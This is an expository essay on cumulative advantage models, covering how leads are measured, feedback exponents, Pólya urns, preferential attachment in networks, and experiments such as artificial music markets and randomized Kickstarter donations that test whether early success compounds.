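# Cumulative advantage models and when head starts compound or decay

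## What a lead is and when it grows

Cumulative advantage is the tendency of an early lead to bring further gains to whoever holds it. Sociologists have used the idea to explain why a few scientists receive most of the recognition in their field, economists to explain why one technology can take over a market, and network scientists to explain why a small number of web pages receive a large share of all links. Their models differ considerably, but all bear on whether one competitor's initial lead over another grows, holds or shrinks. People now ask the same question about the companies and countries that develop artificial intelligence.

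Whether a lead has grown depends on what one measures, because the gap between two competitors can grow by one measure but not by another.

### Ways to measure a lead

If two economies have outputs of 200 and 100 and both grow at 3% a year, the absolute gap is the difference between their levels, 100. The ratio lead is the leader's level divided by the follower's, which is 2. The leader's share of the total held by all competitors is two thirds. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. Output growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23.4 years, so the lag is about 23.4 years if the leader has always grown at that rate. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped growing. It is also about 23.4 years here, because the follower grows at the same 3%.

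Fifty years later the outputs are about 877 and 438. The gap has more than quadrupled, from 100 to 438, but the ratio is still 2, the richer economy's share is still two thirds, and the follower is still 23.4 years behind. Whether the lead has grown therefore depends on how it is measured.

In *What Is the Matthew Effect?*, Rigney sides with the first commentator. His example is a pair of bank accounts, one with $1,000 and one with $100, both earning 10% a year. The gap grows from $900 to $2,335 in ten years and to more than $12 million in a hundred, while the ratio stays at 10 to 1. He counts this as a growing advantage because people spend dollars, not percentage points. That seems right for purchasing power, but the ratio is more useful for judging whether a rival could match someone's spending or what share of a market they hold.

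The gap and the ratio can also move in opposite directions. *Dirac's Dilemma of the Economy of Inheritance* (2026) contains a model in which each family's wealth W earns a return r and each family adds the same labour income Y in every period, so that W(t+1) = (1 + r)·W(t) + Y. The paper concludes that the richer family's advantage expands roughly as (1 + r)^t, and for the gap this is correct. But suppose the two families start with 200 and 100, earn 3% and each add 10 per period. After fifty periods the gap is 438, exactly as with the two economies, because equal incomes cancel out of the difference. The families now own about 2,005 and 1,566, however, and the ratio has dropped from 2 to 1.28. (The paper adds that richer families also tend to earn more, which would work against the drop.)

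When a new competitor enters, a leader's share can fall even as its ratio lead over an existing rival grows. A leader with 60 customers and a single rival with 40 has a share of 60% and a ratio lead of 1.5. If the leader grows to 80, the rival stays at 40 and a newcomer arrives with another 40, the leader's ratio lead over the old rival rises to 2, but its share falls to 50%.

Ratios depend on the scale. Perc (2014), in *The Matthew effect in empirical data*, illustrates how the rich get richer with three circles of diameter 5, 4 and 3. Each step squares the diameters, giving 25, 16 and 9, and then 625, 256 and 81. The largest circle begins 1.67 times as wide as the smallest and ends 7.7 times as wide. This is faster than the growth in proportion to size that Perc describes, which would have kept the diameters at 5 to 3. On a logarithmic scale, Perc notes, the relative differences do not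 change. A ratio is therefore meaningful only where the scale has a natural zero and equal units, as with dollars, papers or customers. It is much less clear that test scores meet these conditions. The calendar lag avoids this difficulty, because relabelling the levels does not change the date on which the leader passed any of them.

The right measure of a lead depends on the purpose. Most of the models below concern relative position, so here a lead "compounds" when the ratio lead rises and "decays" when the ratio lead falls towards one.

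### The growth law

The simplest model that gives an answer has two competitors who do not affect each other at all. The level x of each grows by the rule

dx/dt = k·x^p

where dx/dt is the gain per unit of time, k is a constant that sets the speed, and p is the feedback exponent, the power to which the present level enters into further gains. At p = 0 the present level makes no difference and everyone gains k per unit of time. At p = 1 a competitor with twice the level gains twice as much, as with compound interest. At p = 2 it gains four times as much. Perc writes the same rule for networks and citations with the letter γ in place of p.

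To see what happens to the ratio, divide both sides by x. The percentage growth rate of each competitor is then k·x^(p−1). If p is above 1, this rate rises with the level, so whoever is ahead also grows faster in percentage terms and the lead compounds. If p equals 1, both grow at the rate k and the ratio holds. If p is below 1, the leader grows more slowly in percentage terms and the ratio falls towards one. In symbols, with L for the leader, F for the follower and r for the ratio lead,

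(dr/dt)/r = k·(x_L^(p−1) − x_F^(p−1))

and the bracket is positive, zero or negative according to whether p is above, at or below 1. The constant k multiplies the bracket but cannot change its sign. So faster growth all round does not in itself favour the leader; it only brings the result forward.

The absolute gap has a lower threshold for growth. It changes at the rate k·(x_L^p − x_F^p), which is positive for any p above 0. When p is between 0 and 1, the absolute gap grows while the relative gap shrinks, which probably explains a fair number of disagreements about whether a leader is "pulling away."

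Some numbers help. Let the leader start at 1.2 and the follower at 1.0, with k = 1.

At p = 0.5, the square root of x rises by 0.5 per unit of time. The competitors' square roots start at 1.095 and 1, and after 10 units they reach 6.095 and 6. Squaring these gives levels of 37.15 and 36, a ratio of 1.03. The percentage lead shrank because both square roots grew by the same amount, which made the initial difference small by comparison. The follower did not copy anything or work harder, but its level had to grow 36-fold for the 20% lead to shrink to 3%.

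At p = 1 both levels grow by the same factor, about 22,000 in 10 units of time, and the ratio stays at 1.2.

At p = 1.5, one divided by the square root of x falls by 0.5 per unit of time. It starts at 0.913 for the leader and 1 for the follower. After 1.7 units it has fallen to 0.063 and 0.150, which correspond to levels of 253 and 44.4, a ratio of about 5.7. It reaches zero, where the level becomes infinite, at 1.83 units for the leader and 2.0 for the follower. Growth whose percentage rate keeps rising is called superexponential. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a value of p above 1 can describe only a limited period of history, and something outside the law has to end that period.

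| Feedback exponent p | Time elapsed | Leader | Follower | Gap | Ratio lead | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any (start) | 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.20 | as below |
| 0.5 | 10 | 37.15 | 36.00 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 0.191 |
| 1 | 10 | 26,432 | 22,026 | 4,405 | 1.20 | 0.182 |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 253.0 | 44.4 | 208.5 | 5.69 | 0.174 |

### Why the calendar lag stays put

The lag differs slightly between rows of the table because the time the follower needs to grow from 1.0 to 1.2 depends on the exponent. Within a row, the lag is constant. At p = 1.5, the follower is 0.174 units of time behind both when the ratio is 1.2 and when it is 5.7.

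This is because a competitor's growth depends only on its present level, not on the date. When the follower reaches 1.2, it grows from there exactly as the leader did. It follows the leader's path at a later time, so the catch-up time equals the calendar lag in all three cases.

The ratio lead is the growth along the path during one lag. More exactly, the logarithm of the ratio equals the lag multiplied by the average growth rate over it, so a lag of 23.4 years at 3% annual growth gives a ratio of 2. With a fixed lag, the ratio can rise only if percentage growth speeds up, which happens when p is above 1. If a rival has stayed "one year behind" for a decade, the ratio lead may have compounded, held or decayed, depending on whether percentage growth has sped up, stayed the same or slowed.

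The lag changes only if one of the model's assumptions fails, for example if the competitors differ. If the richer of the two economies grows at 4% a year and the poorer at 3%, the ratio rises from 2 to 3.24 in fifty years and the calendar lag from 17.7 to 30 years. The catch-up time, which depends on the follower's slower growth, rises from 23.4 to almost 40 years. The ratio rises here although p is exactly 1 for both, so a rising ratio doesn't prove that the feedback exponent is high, since the leader may just have a larger k.

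Or both competitors may draw on an outside input that grows with time, such as cheaper equipment from the same suppliers. In the growth law, k then rises for both at once. The rule for the ratio still holds, because k cannot change the sign of the bracket, but the lag changes. With p = 1, a ratio lead of 1.2 is a lag of 1.9 years as long as both grow at 10% a year. If the outside input raises their growth to a steady 40%, the ratio is still 1.2 but the lag falls to about six and a half months. If growth instead slows to 2%, the lag rises to nine years. So the lag can shrink or lengthen even when neither competitor is gaining on the other in relative terms.

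Finally, a lead can change because the competitors interact. It shrinks when a follower learns from the leader, and it grows when the leader takes customers or staff from a rival.

### The Matthew effect and what "cumulative" means

The best-known description of this kind of feedback is older than most of the formal work on it, and it concerns scientists. The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1968), in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, drew on interviews that his colleague Harriet Zuckerman had held with American Nobel laureates. The laureates remarked again and again that famous scientists get too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for comparable work. It happened mainly with joint papers and with discoveries that several people had made independently. Merton named the pattern the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew by which those who have shall receive more. (He later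 conceded that the article had leaned so heavily on Zuckerman's material that she should have been its co-author.)

Misplaced credit is unjust, but it becomes cumulative only because scientists can use recognition to get better facilities, which help them do work that earns more recognition. Merton saw the same loop among institutions. Six American universities had trained 22% of the doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69% of the doctorates who later won a Nobel prize. Merton noted that leading universities are also good at spotting talent early, so these figures don't show how much of the gap the loop caused.

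Merton's two descriptions of cumulative advantage place different requirements on the exponent p. In 1968 he described a principle by which the rich get richer "at a rate that makes the poor become relatively poorer". This means the ratio between them grows, which under the growth law requires either a p above 1 or a larger k for the leader. Twenty years later, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, he wrote of gaps that widen "until dampened by countervailing processes". Any p above 0 is enough for a gap to widen. He also warned in that paper against extrapolating local exponentials, and the warning applies even more strongly to p = 1.5, where extrapolated growth reaches infinity in finite time.

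In 1974, the sociologists Allison and Stewart proposed looking for cumulative advantage in the careers of scientists. Their criterion, as *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) restates it, is that gains should increase with the level already attained, which is the weaker condition, p above 0. Their test was whether inequality rises as scientists get older. But Allison, Long and Krauze (1982), in *Cumulative Advantage and Inequality in Science*, showed that a mathematical model of cumulative advantage does not imply rising inequality unless the rate of advantage differs from person to person. Under the growth law with p = 1 and the same k for everyone, those ahead gain more each year than those behind, but all ratios stay constant, and so does any measure of inequality that depends only on ratios. In the cohorts of chemists and biochemists that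 Allison and colleagues followed, inequality rose for publications but not for citations.

By the 2000s "cumulative advantage" had several meanings, which DiPrete and Eirich (2006) set out to separate in *Cumulative Advantage as a Mechanism for Inequality*. The most useful distinction here is between an advantage that multiplies itself, because what someone already has raises what they gain next, and a fixed advantage, whose effects merely add up. A fixed advantage is a favourable position, such as a post in a well-equipped laboratory, that yields the same bonus every year however much its holder has accumulated. *Do workers accumulate resources during continuous employment and lose them during unemployment*, a study of work and well-being, similarly distinguishes getting a higher rate of return on larger initial resources from spending longer in a favourable condition.

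A steady advantage can look like one that multiplies itself. Suppose that a scientist in a good laboratory writes six papers a year and an equally able one elsewhere writes five. After ten years they have 60 and 50 papers, and after thirty years 180 and 150. The gap has tripled without any feedback, while the ratio has stayed at 1.2. In the growth law, this is p = 0 with a different k for each scientist. If the good laboratory then closes and both scientists write five papers a year, the gap stays at 30 papers, and after another thirty years the ratio is down to 1.1. If the advantage had multiplied itself, the 180 papers would have kept attracting grants and students, and the gap would have kept widening after the laboratory closed.

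Researchers still use the term "cumulative advantage" in different ways. In *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis*, Bask and Bask use it for a single person's rise over time. They measure divergence separately, by the distance between two people's paths, which is similar to the absolute gap, and point out that two people can both rise while that distance shrinks. In *Cumulative advantage*, Lynn and Espy (2021) apply the term to differences among the paths of a whole group. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2023), in *Inferring Cumulative Advantage from Longitudinal Records*, know of no precise mathematical definition that holds in general. Readers therefore have to check whether an author who calls an advantage "cumulative" means a gap, a ratio or a steady bonus.

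The growth law resolves that ambiguity but leaves out chance, strategic choice and copying, any of which can reverse its prediction. Gelastopoulos and colleagues note that in cumulative advantage models generally, random early successes can drive lasting differences between competitors who began as equals. The constant k represents effort and investment, among other things, and competitors choose these partly in response to each other. A comfortable leader may ease off, and a follower may try harder or give up. A follower that can copy gains more the further behind it is, which pulls the ratio towards 1 even while an exponent above 1 pushes it up.

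## Preferential attachment and the role of early luck

Under the growth law, two competitors that start equal stay equal, whatever the exponent. But customers, citations and links arrive one at a time, and luck partly determines who gets each one. Under preferential attachment, a competitor's chance of getting the next one rises with the number it already has, so a lucky start improves its odds of getting later ones.

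### The Pólya urn

The mathematician George Pólya's urn model starts with one red ball and one blue ball in an urn. Each step consists of drawing a ball at random and returning it with a new ball of the same colour. The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red again is 2/3. After two draws, the urn holds three red balls and one blue, two of each, or one red and three blue, each with probability 1/3. After any number of draws, all possible splits are equally likely.

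As the urn fills up, a single ball changes the shares less and less, so the red share settles down. Where it settles is random. From a start of one ball each, the final share is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100%. An observer who found red steady at 80% over the last million draws might well suspect that red balls have some merit that blue balls lack, and only rerunning the process would show otherwise. (Some experimenters have done roughly this with people, by handing out early success at random.)

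Luck in the early draws affects the final share most. The first two draws account for half of its variance, the first 18 for 90%, and the first 198 for 99%.

In the growth law, the urn has an exponent of 1, because a colour with twice as many balls gains new ones twice as fast on average. With two red balls and one blue, the next draw raises red's share to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and lowers it to 1/2 with probability 1/3. The average is 2/3, the same as before the draw. Luck can therefore raise or lower the leader's share, but the feedback does not change it on average.

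A 2-to-1 head start is more likely to last when the starting numbers are larger. In a Pólya urn, a colour that starts with 2 balls against 1 ends with the majority with probability 0.75, while one that starts with 20 against 10 does so with probability 0.97. The colour's final share averages two thirds in both cases, but its standard deviation is about 24 percentage points from the small start and 8.5 from the large one.

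Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1991), in *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics*, use urns to model two equally useful technologies whose adopters consult earlier users. (W. Brian Arthur's better-known model of adoption also gives the adopters different tastes.) If each newcomer asks one earlier user and makes the same choice, the result is Pólya's urn, and any division of the market can emerge. If newcomers sometimes make the opposite choice, however rarely, the market always ends up evenly divided, but this may take a very long time. If one newcomer in ten does this, the average distance from an even split halves each time the market grows 32-fold. If only one in a hundred does, the market must grow about a million billion times over to halve that distance, so early luck is permanent for practical purposes even though its effect vanishes in the limit.

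### From plant genera to web pages

In 1925 the statistician Udny Yule used a rule of this kind to explain why a few genera of plants contain very many species. Any species can split in two, so a genus with many species gains new ones faster. Herbert Simon generalized the argument in 1955. In his version, the next word in a text is sometimes new and otherwise repeats an earlier word, chosen with probability proportional to how often it has appeared. Kunegis, Blattner and Moser (2013), in *Preferential Attachment in Online Networks*, credit Simon with a clean explanation of how such a rule produces a power law, a distribution in which the number of items with a given count falls as a fixed power of that count. With a power of 3, items with 200 links are one eighth as common as items with 100.

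The historian of science Derek de Solla Price applied the rule to citations and called it cumulative advantage. *First to Market is not Everything* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) dates his proposal to 1965, though he published his full mathematical treatment in 1976.

*Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (Barabási and Albert, 1999) presents the version of preferential attachment that network scientists know best. It reports power laws with exponents of about 2.1 for links to web pages and 2.3 for the co-stars of film actors. In its model, a new node joins the network at every step and forms m links to existing nodes, choosing each node with a probability proportional to the number of links it already has. This gives a power law with an exponent of 3. The stable power law disappeared when Barabási and Albert removed either the arrival of new nodes or the preference for well-connected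 ones.

The growth of a single node is easy to work out. After t steps the network has about mt links, and so 2mt link ends. A node with k links therefore attracts each new link with probability k/2mt, and because m new links arrive per step, it gains k/2t links per step on average. For a node that arrived at step t_i, the solution is

k = m·(t/t_i)^0.5

If each new node adds five links (m = 5), a node that joined at step 100 has 50 links at step 10,000, and one that joined at step 400 has 25. At step 1,000,000 they have 500 and 250. The gap widens, which Barabási and Albert describe as an initial difference that increases as the network grows, but the ratio stays at two. The same ratio holds for any two nodes whose arrival steps differ by a factor of four, so the relative lead neither compounds nor decays.

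Whether the younger node's lag grows depends on how time is measured. The younger node reaches 50 links at step 40,000, 30,000 steps after the older one did, and the lag in steps keeps growing because each node's percentage growth slows. If the number of nodes grows exponentially, however, t/t_i depends only on the node's age, and the lag in years stays constant. Similarly, *Time-invariant degree growth in preferential attachment network models* (2020) reports that the average number of links at a given age in citation networks does not depend on the date of entry.

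The square-root rule describes averages, and individual nodes vary widely around them. Suppose each newcomer brings only one link. When the younger node arrives, the node four times older has two links on average. *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks* (Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, 2000) gives a formula for links by age, which implies that the older node still has just one link half of the time, two a quarter of the time, three an eighth of the time, and so on. From then on, the two nodes gain links in the same way that two colours gain balls in Pólya's urn. The younger node ends ahead with probability 1/2 from one link against one, 1/4 from one against two, 1/8 from one against three, and so on. Weighting these probabilities by how often each starting point occurs and adding them up gives the younger node a 1/3 chance of ending ahead, even though arriving four times later halves its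 expected links.

### Weaker and stronger feedback

If a competitor's chance of a gain is proportional to the number it already holds raised to the power p, the outcome depends heavily on whether the set of competitors is fixed or new ones keep arriving.

Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher, in *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*, studied a fixed set of bins, which represent competing products, and balls, which represent customers. Each new ball joins a bin with probability proportional to the number of balls already there, raised to the power p. They found that the shares even out if p is below 1, while one bin takes all but a negligible fraction if p is above 1. Oliveira, in *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*, sets out a sharper result that goes back to a model of neuron growth. If p is above 1, one bin eventually receives every new ball, which is monopoly in the strict sense.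 If p is between 1/2 and 1, there is no monopoly, but one bin eventually takes the lead for good. If p is 1/2 or below, the lead keeps changing forever.

When p is between 1/2 and 1, there is a permanent leader, but its lead, measured as a ratio, falls towards one, as in the growth law. When p is 1/2 or less, the growth law still gives a permanent leader, but there is none once chance is included.

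The proof gives each bin its own clock, and a bin with n balls waits a random time, 1/n^p on average, for its next ball. The order in which balls arrive is then exactly that of the original process. If p is above 1, the waiting times add up to a finite total (about 1.64 on average for a bin that starts with one ball at p = 2), so each bin would collect infinitely many balls by some finite moment. One bin gets there first, through luck or a head start, while the other still holds a finite number. The original process counts balls rather than clock time, so all of it takes place before that moment, and the other bin never exceeds that number.

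The boundary at 1/2 comes from the variances of the waiting times, which are 1/n^(2p). If p is above 1/2, the sum of these variances is finite, so the remaining luck eventually becomes too small to change the leader. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) extends both conditions to feedback that is itself random.

Mitzenmacher, Oliveira and Spencer (2004), in *A Scaling Result for Explosive Processes*, derived the leader's chance of monopoly when p is above 1. If the leader starts with a + λ·√(a/(4p − 2)) balls, where a is half of the initial total, then for large a this chance is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below λ. A leader with 105 balls against 95 wins 84% of the time at p = 1.5 and 89% at p = 2, while the same start in Pólya's urn gives a 76% chance of ending with the majority. At p = 2, the formula gives a leader with the same ratio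 only about a 71% chance for 21 balls against 19, but near certainty for 10,500 against 9,500. A small percentage lead therefore becomes more decisive as the initial number of balls or the strength of the feedback increases.

A monopoly can take a long time to emerge. Oliveira shows in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* that, with p above 1, a bin with 52% of a large number of balls will almost never fall back to 51%. But the chance that the eventual loser still holds, say, 40% after n balls falls only in proportion to n^(1−p). At p = 1.5, cutting that chance to a tenth takes a hundred times as many balls. Even then, according to *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024), it is not unusual for losers to win a few late draws.

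A leader can also stay ahead for a long time under weak feedback. At p = 1/4, the time until a bin with a given majority share loses its lead grows with the cube of the starting number of balls. Oliveira's formula therefore implies that a leader with the same share stays ahead about a thousand times longer in a market that starts ten times larger, although it is certain to lose the lead eventually.

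Feedback need not follow a power function. If each adopter in Dosi and colleagues' model asks three earlier users and follows the majority 90% of the time, the market settles at about 85% to 15%, and luck determines which technology gets the larger share. If adopters follow the majority only 80% of the time, the market settles at an even split. (Dosi and colleagues place the dividing line between these outcomes at 50% for every sample size above one, but for a sample of three it works out to five sixths.) Shares can therefore stop well short of monopoly if feedback is strong at middling market shares and weak at high ones.

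### When newcomers keep arriving

In a growing network, each newcomer can also receive later links. Krapivsky and colleagues solved this case for newcomers that form one link each, where a node's chance of receiving that link is proportional to its existing number of links raised to the power p. Below p = 1, very well-connected nodes are much rarer than under a power law, and the top node's links grow only as a power of the logarithm of network size. At p = 1, they grow as the square root of network size. In both cases, the top node's share of all links shrinks towards zero, even if it is far ahead of any single rival. Above p = 1, one node receives nearly all links.

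"Nearly all" is a weaker claim here than in a fixed set of bins, at least for p up to 2. Suppose one node holds N links and N others hold one each. The next link goes to one of the others with probability N/(N + N^p), or roughly N^(1−p). At p = 1.5 and N = 1,000,000, this is one in a thousand. The probability keeps falling, but so slowly that the number of links the leading node misses grows without limit. It misses about 2,000 of the first million links and 20,000 of the first hundred million. The total is finite only when p is above 2.

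| Feedback exponent p | Fixed set of competitors | Network with constant entry |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/2 | Shares even out and the lead changes hands for ever | Top node's share of links falls to zero |
| between 1/2 and 1 | Shares even out, but one competitor eventually leads for good | Top node's share of links falls to zero |
| 1 | Shares settle at random values | Top node's share of links falls to zero |
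| above 1, up to 2 | One competitor gets every gain after some point | One node's share of new links tends to 100%, but others gain links without limit |
| above 2 | One competitor gets every gain after some point | One node gets all but a finite number of links |

When p is above 2, there is a positive probability that the first node receives every link. *The Magic of Networks Grown by Redirection* (2023) calls such a node a "bible". At p = 3, the probability is 27%.

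### Late but fitter entrants

All these models treat competitors as equally good, so only timing and luck can set them apart. In *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks* (2001), Bianconi and Barabási gave each node a fixed fitness and made its chance of gaining a new link proportional to its fitness times the number of links it already had. In the growth law, this corresponds to p = 1 with a different k for each competitor. The number of links a node has then grows as t/t_i raised to a power proportional to its fitness.

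A newcomer eventually overtakes an incumbent if and only if it is fitter, and its arrival date affects only how long this takes. Suppose an incumbent arrives at step 100 and its links grow as time to the power 0.5. A newcomer that arrives at step 400 and is 20% fitter, with a power of 0.6, draws level at step 409,600, when each has 64 times its initial links. If the newcomer is instead 50% fitter, with a power of 0.75, it draws level at step 6,400. In a network that doubles in size every year, catching up takes ten years with the 20% advantage and four with the 50% advantage.

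This depends on p being 1. When p is above 1, a newcomer narrows the ratio of the incumbent's links to its own only if its fitness advantage, also expressed as a ratio, exceeds that link ratio raised to the power p − 1. If the incumbent has 10,000 times as many links, the newcomer must be more than 10 times fitter at p = 1.25 and more than 10,000 times fitter at p = 2. When p is below 1, the newcomer can narrow the ratio even if it is somewhat less fit.

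Borgs and colleagues proved that, across the network as a whole when p is 1, early arrivals keep their advantage if all nodes are equally fit. If fitness varies, fitter nodes grow faster, and if exceptionally fit entrants are rare enough, a fixed fraction of links keeps moving to ever fitter newcomers. This happens exactly when the average of f/(h − f) over all entrants is below 1, where f is an entrant's fitness and h is the highest fitness possible. For example, suppose fitness ranges from 0 to 1 with density 3(1 − f)^2, so that one entrant in a thousand exceeds 0.9. The average is then 1/2. For any date, at least half of the links that nodes have received will eventually belong to nodes fitter than any that existed then.

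In *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, Bianconi and Barabási called this regime "winner-takes-all" because a single node captures a fixed fraction of the links. The proof by Borgs and colleagues suggests that no node keeps such a fraction permanently. Each node's number of links grows as t raised to a power below 1, so its share eventually falls to zero as fitter nodes arrive.

### Measured exponents

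Measuring p requires knowing when each link formed. In *Measuring preferential attachment for evolving networks*, Jeong, Néda and Barabási took the nodes present at a given date and counted which of them received links during a short period afterwards. They estimated the exponent by comparing nodes that had many links with nodes that had few. They found 0.95 for citations to papers from one physics journal, 1.05 for the internet, 0.79 for co-authorship in neuroscience and 0.81 for film actors. The internet figure is based on a single year, and the other three are uncertain by ±0.1. The range for citations, 0.85 to 1.05, includes both slow decay and slow compounding.

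Under the growth law, a small percentage lead changes in proportion to the level raised to the power p − 1.

| Network | Source | p | Effect on a small percentage lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, one physics journal | Jeong and colleagues | 0.95 | Halves with each million-fold growth |
| Internet | Jeong and colleagues | 1.05 | Doubles with each million-fold growth |
| Co-authors in neuroscience | Jeong and colleagues | 0.79 | Halves with each 27-fold growth |
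| Film actors | Jeong and colleagues | 0.81 | Halves with each 38-fold growth |

An exponent within 0.05 of 1 has almost the same effect as an exponent of 1, because few competitors ever grow the million-fold needed to make the difference clear. At 0.8, a head start does decay, but slowly.

Later estimates differ from these, sometimes considerably. For citations, *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) reports an exponent of about 1.25 from large datasets on scientific papers and patents. At that value, a small percentage lead doubles with each 16-fold growth. It also finds that a paper's power to attract citations fades roughly as the inverse square of its age, which works against old leaders. For film actors, *Correlations in Bipartite Collaboration Networks* reports an exponent of 0.65, compared with the 0.81 found by Jeong and colleagues. It also gives exponents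 of 0.6 to 0.75 for scientific collaborations, and notes that an earlier study by the physicist Mark Newman found linear attachment instead.

Part of the disagreement may come from using a single exponent for a whole network, which combines different kinds of link. When Jeong and colleagues measured them separately, they found an exponent of 0.7 to 1 for links formed by new actors and one very close to 1 for links between established actors.

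Kunegis and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 47 online networks. They compared the links each node had when the network reached three quarters of its final size with the links it gained afterwards. The exponent relating the two was below 1 in 70% of the networks, including those for ratings, messages and friendships, and above 1 in the other 30%, including all the editions of Wikipedia they studied. They also checked whether networks with exponents above 1 had an unusually dominant top node. The agreement was moderate for exponents well away from 1 and broke down close to it. To take logarithms, they added 0.1 to every node's count of new links, which affects their estimates somewhat and matters most for nodes that gained none.

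Most studies have no dates and infer preferential attachment from the shape of the final distribution, which is weak evidence. Krapivsky and colleagues found that for p between about 0.8 and 1, the distributions look almost the same up to 1,000 links per node. Kunegis and colleagues point out that networks with p above 1 can also display a power law before one node takes over.

Even knowing when each link formed does not show that success caused further success. If two scientists start at the same time and publish a steady six and five papers a year, their yearly gains are always proportional to their totals. A method that compares gains with totals therefore gives an exponent of 1, although the true feedback exponent is 0 because past papers have no effect on new ones.

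## Telling compounding success from better quality

A competitor that stays ahead may be benefiting from its lead, or it may simply be better. If later success depends on past success, the same competitor would be doing worse today if it had had worse luck at the start. If the cause is a lasting difference in quality, early luck makes no difference, and past results are only evidence of who was better. In the growth law, the first explanation corresponds to a feedback exponent p above 0, and the second to a difference in k.

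Compounding success and better quality can explain the same record equally well. Pólya's urn, for example, produces red, red, blue with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. A coin whose chance of heads was picked at random between 0 and 100% and then fixed produces heads, heads, tails with the same probability, and the match holds for every sequence of any length. Each red ball makes another red more likely, while the coin's chance of heads stays the same and each head is only evidence that the coin favours heads. Because the probabilities always match, no statistical test can tell the two apart from the record alone.

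An intervention can distinguish compounding success from better quality. Adding a second red ball to the urn before the first draw raises the chance of red from 1/2 to 2/3, but crediting the coin with a head it never produced doesn't change its chance of heads. Restarting both processes also distinguishes them, because only the urn settles at a new share each time.

A very unequal distribution of success isn't enough to show feedback either. As van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) point out in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, it can also arise when success rises steeply with some unobserved trait. If each standard deviation of talent triples a singer's sales, a singer three standard deviations above the mean sells 27 times as much as an average one, even without feedback.

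### Eight runs of the same music market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran several separate copies of the same competition. On their website, 14,341 visitors, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were divided among eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads and ran separately. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the visitors who saw no counts.

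Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the visitors who chose independently. A song's market share also varied more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group. Since the songs were the same and visitors were assigned to worlds at random, quality cannot explain the extra variation. Quality still limited the outcomes, because the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

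Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and the second time in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. The column increased both inequality and unpredictability. Part of this increase may be due to position, since people tend to try whatever is at the top of a list, but that is also a way past success brings more success. Visitors could take part only once and could not share opinions, and the researchers expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets.

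*Why is the Pack Persuasive?* (Lynn, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) reports web experiments on choosing teammates. Popularity made candidates look better in some situations and had no effect in others. That impression disappeared once people had made their choice.

### Success given out at random

The other approach is to create the head start experimentally. Van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, gave early success to randomly chosen users of four websites and compared them with users who received nothing. Healy (2014), in *success breeds success up to a point*, quotes many of their results. The averages below exclude the early success that the researchers gave.

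| Website | Sample | Gift | Later success without gift | Later success with gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | 200 new projects | A small donation | 1.11 donations | 2.49 donations |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 new reviews | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 positive ratings |
| Change.org (petitions) | 200 new petitions | 12 signatures | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 signatures |

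The fourth site was Wikipedia. Van de Rijt and colleagues gave awards to some of 521 highly productive editors, and those editors then received more awards from fellow editors than the rest did. The effect on petitions was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). Healy finds the results especially important because these sites try to reward quality by pooling many people's judgements.

A further Kickstarter test varied the size of the gift. Projects received nothing, 1% of their funding goal from one donor, or 4% from four donors. Of the projects that received nothing, 32% went on to attract at least one other donor, compared with 74% of those given 1% and 87% of those given 4%. The first donor made a large difference, but the further increase with four donors was not statistically significant.

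These percentages give a rough value for p. Until an outsider donates, a project has only the donors that the researchers supplied, so under preferential attachment outside donations arrive at a constant rate, proportional to the number of supplied donors raised to the power p. If that rate would bring an average of m donations over the whole period, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m). A chance of 74% corresponds to m = 1.35 and a chance of 87% to m = 2.04. Four times as many donors therefore raised the rate by a factor of 1.51, and 4^p = 1.51 gives a p of about 0.3. If p were 1, the rate would have quadrupled, and more than 99% of the projects with four supplied donors would have attracted an outside donor. At p = 0.3, a small percentage lead halves each time the competitors grow 2.7-fold.

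This estimate is imprecise. Quartz, in *to jumpstart your favorite cause help early*, puts the total number of Kickstarter projects at nearly 300, which leaves fewer than 100 for this test. With about 30 projects in each group, sampling error alone allows any p from 0 to about 0.75. The calculation also treats all projects as equally attractive. If one project in eight had no chance of attracting donors, 87% was close to the maximum, and even strong feedback could not have raised it much. A power function also cannot describe the step from no donors to one, since it predicts that a project without donors never gets any. Perhaps the first donation shows that somebody trusts the project, and later donations add less evidence of trust.

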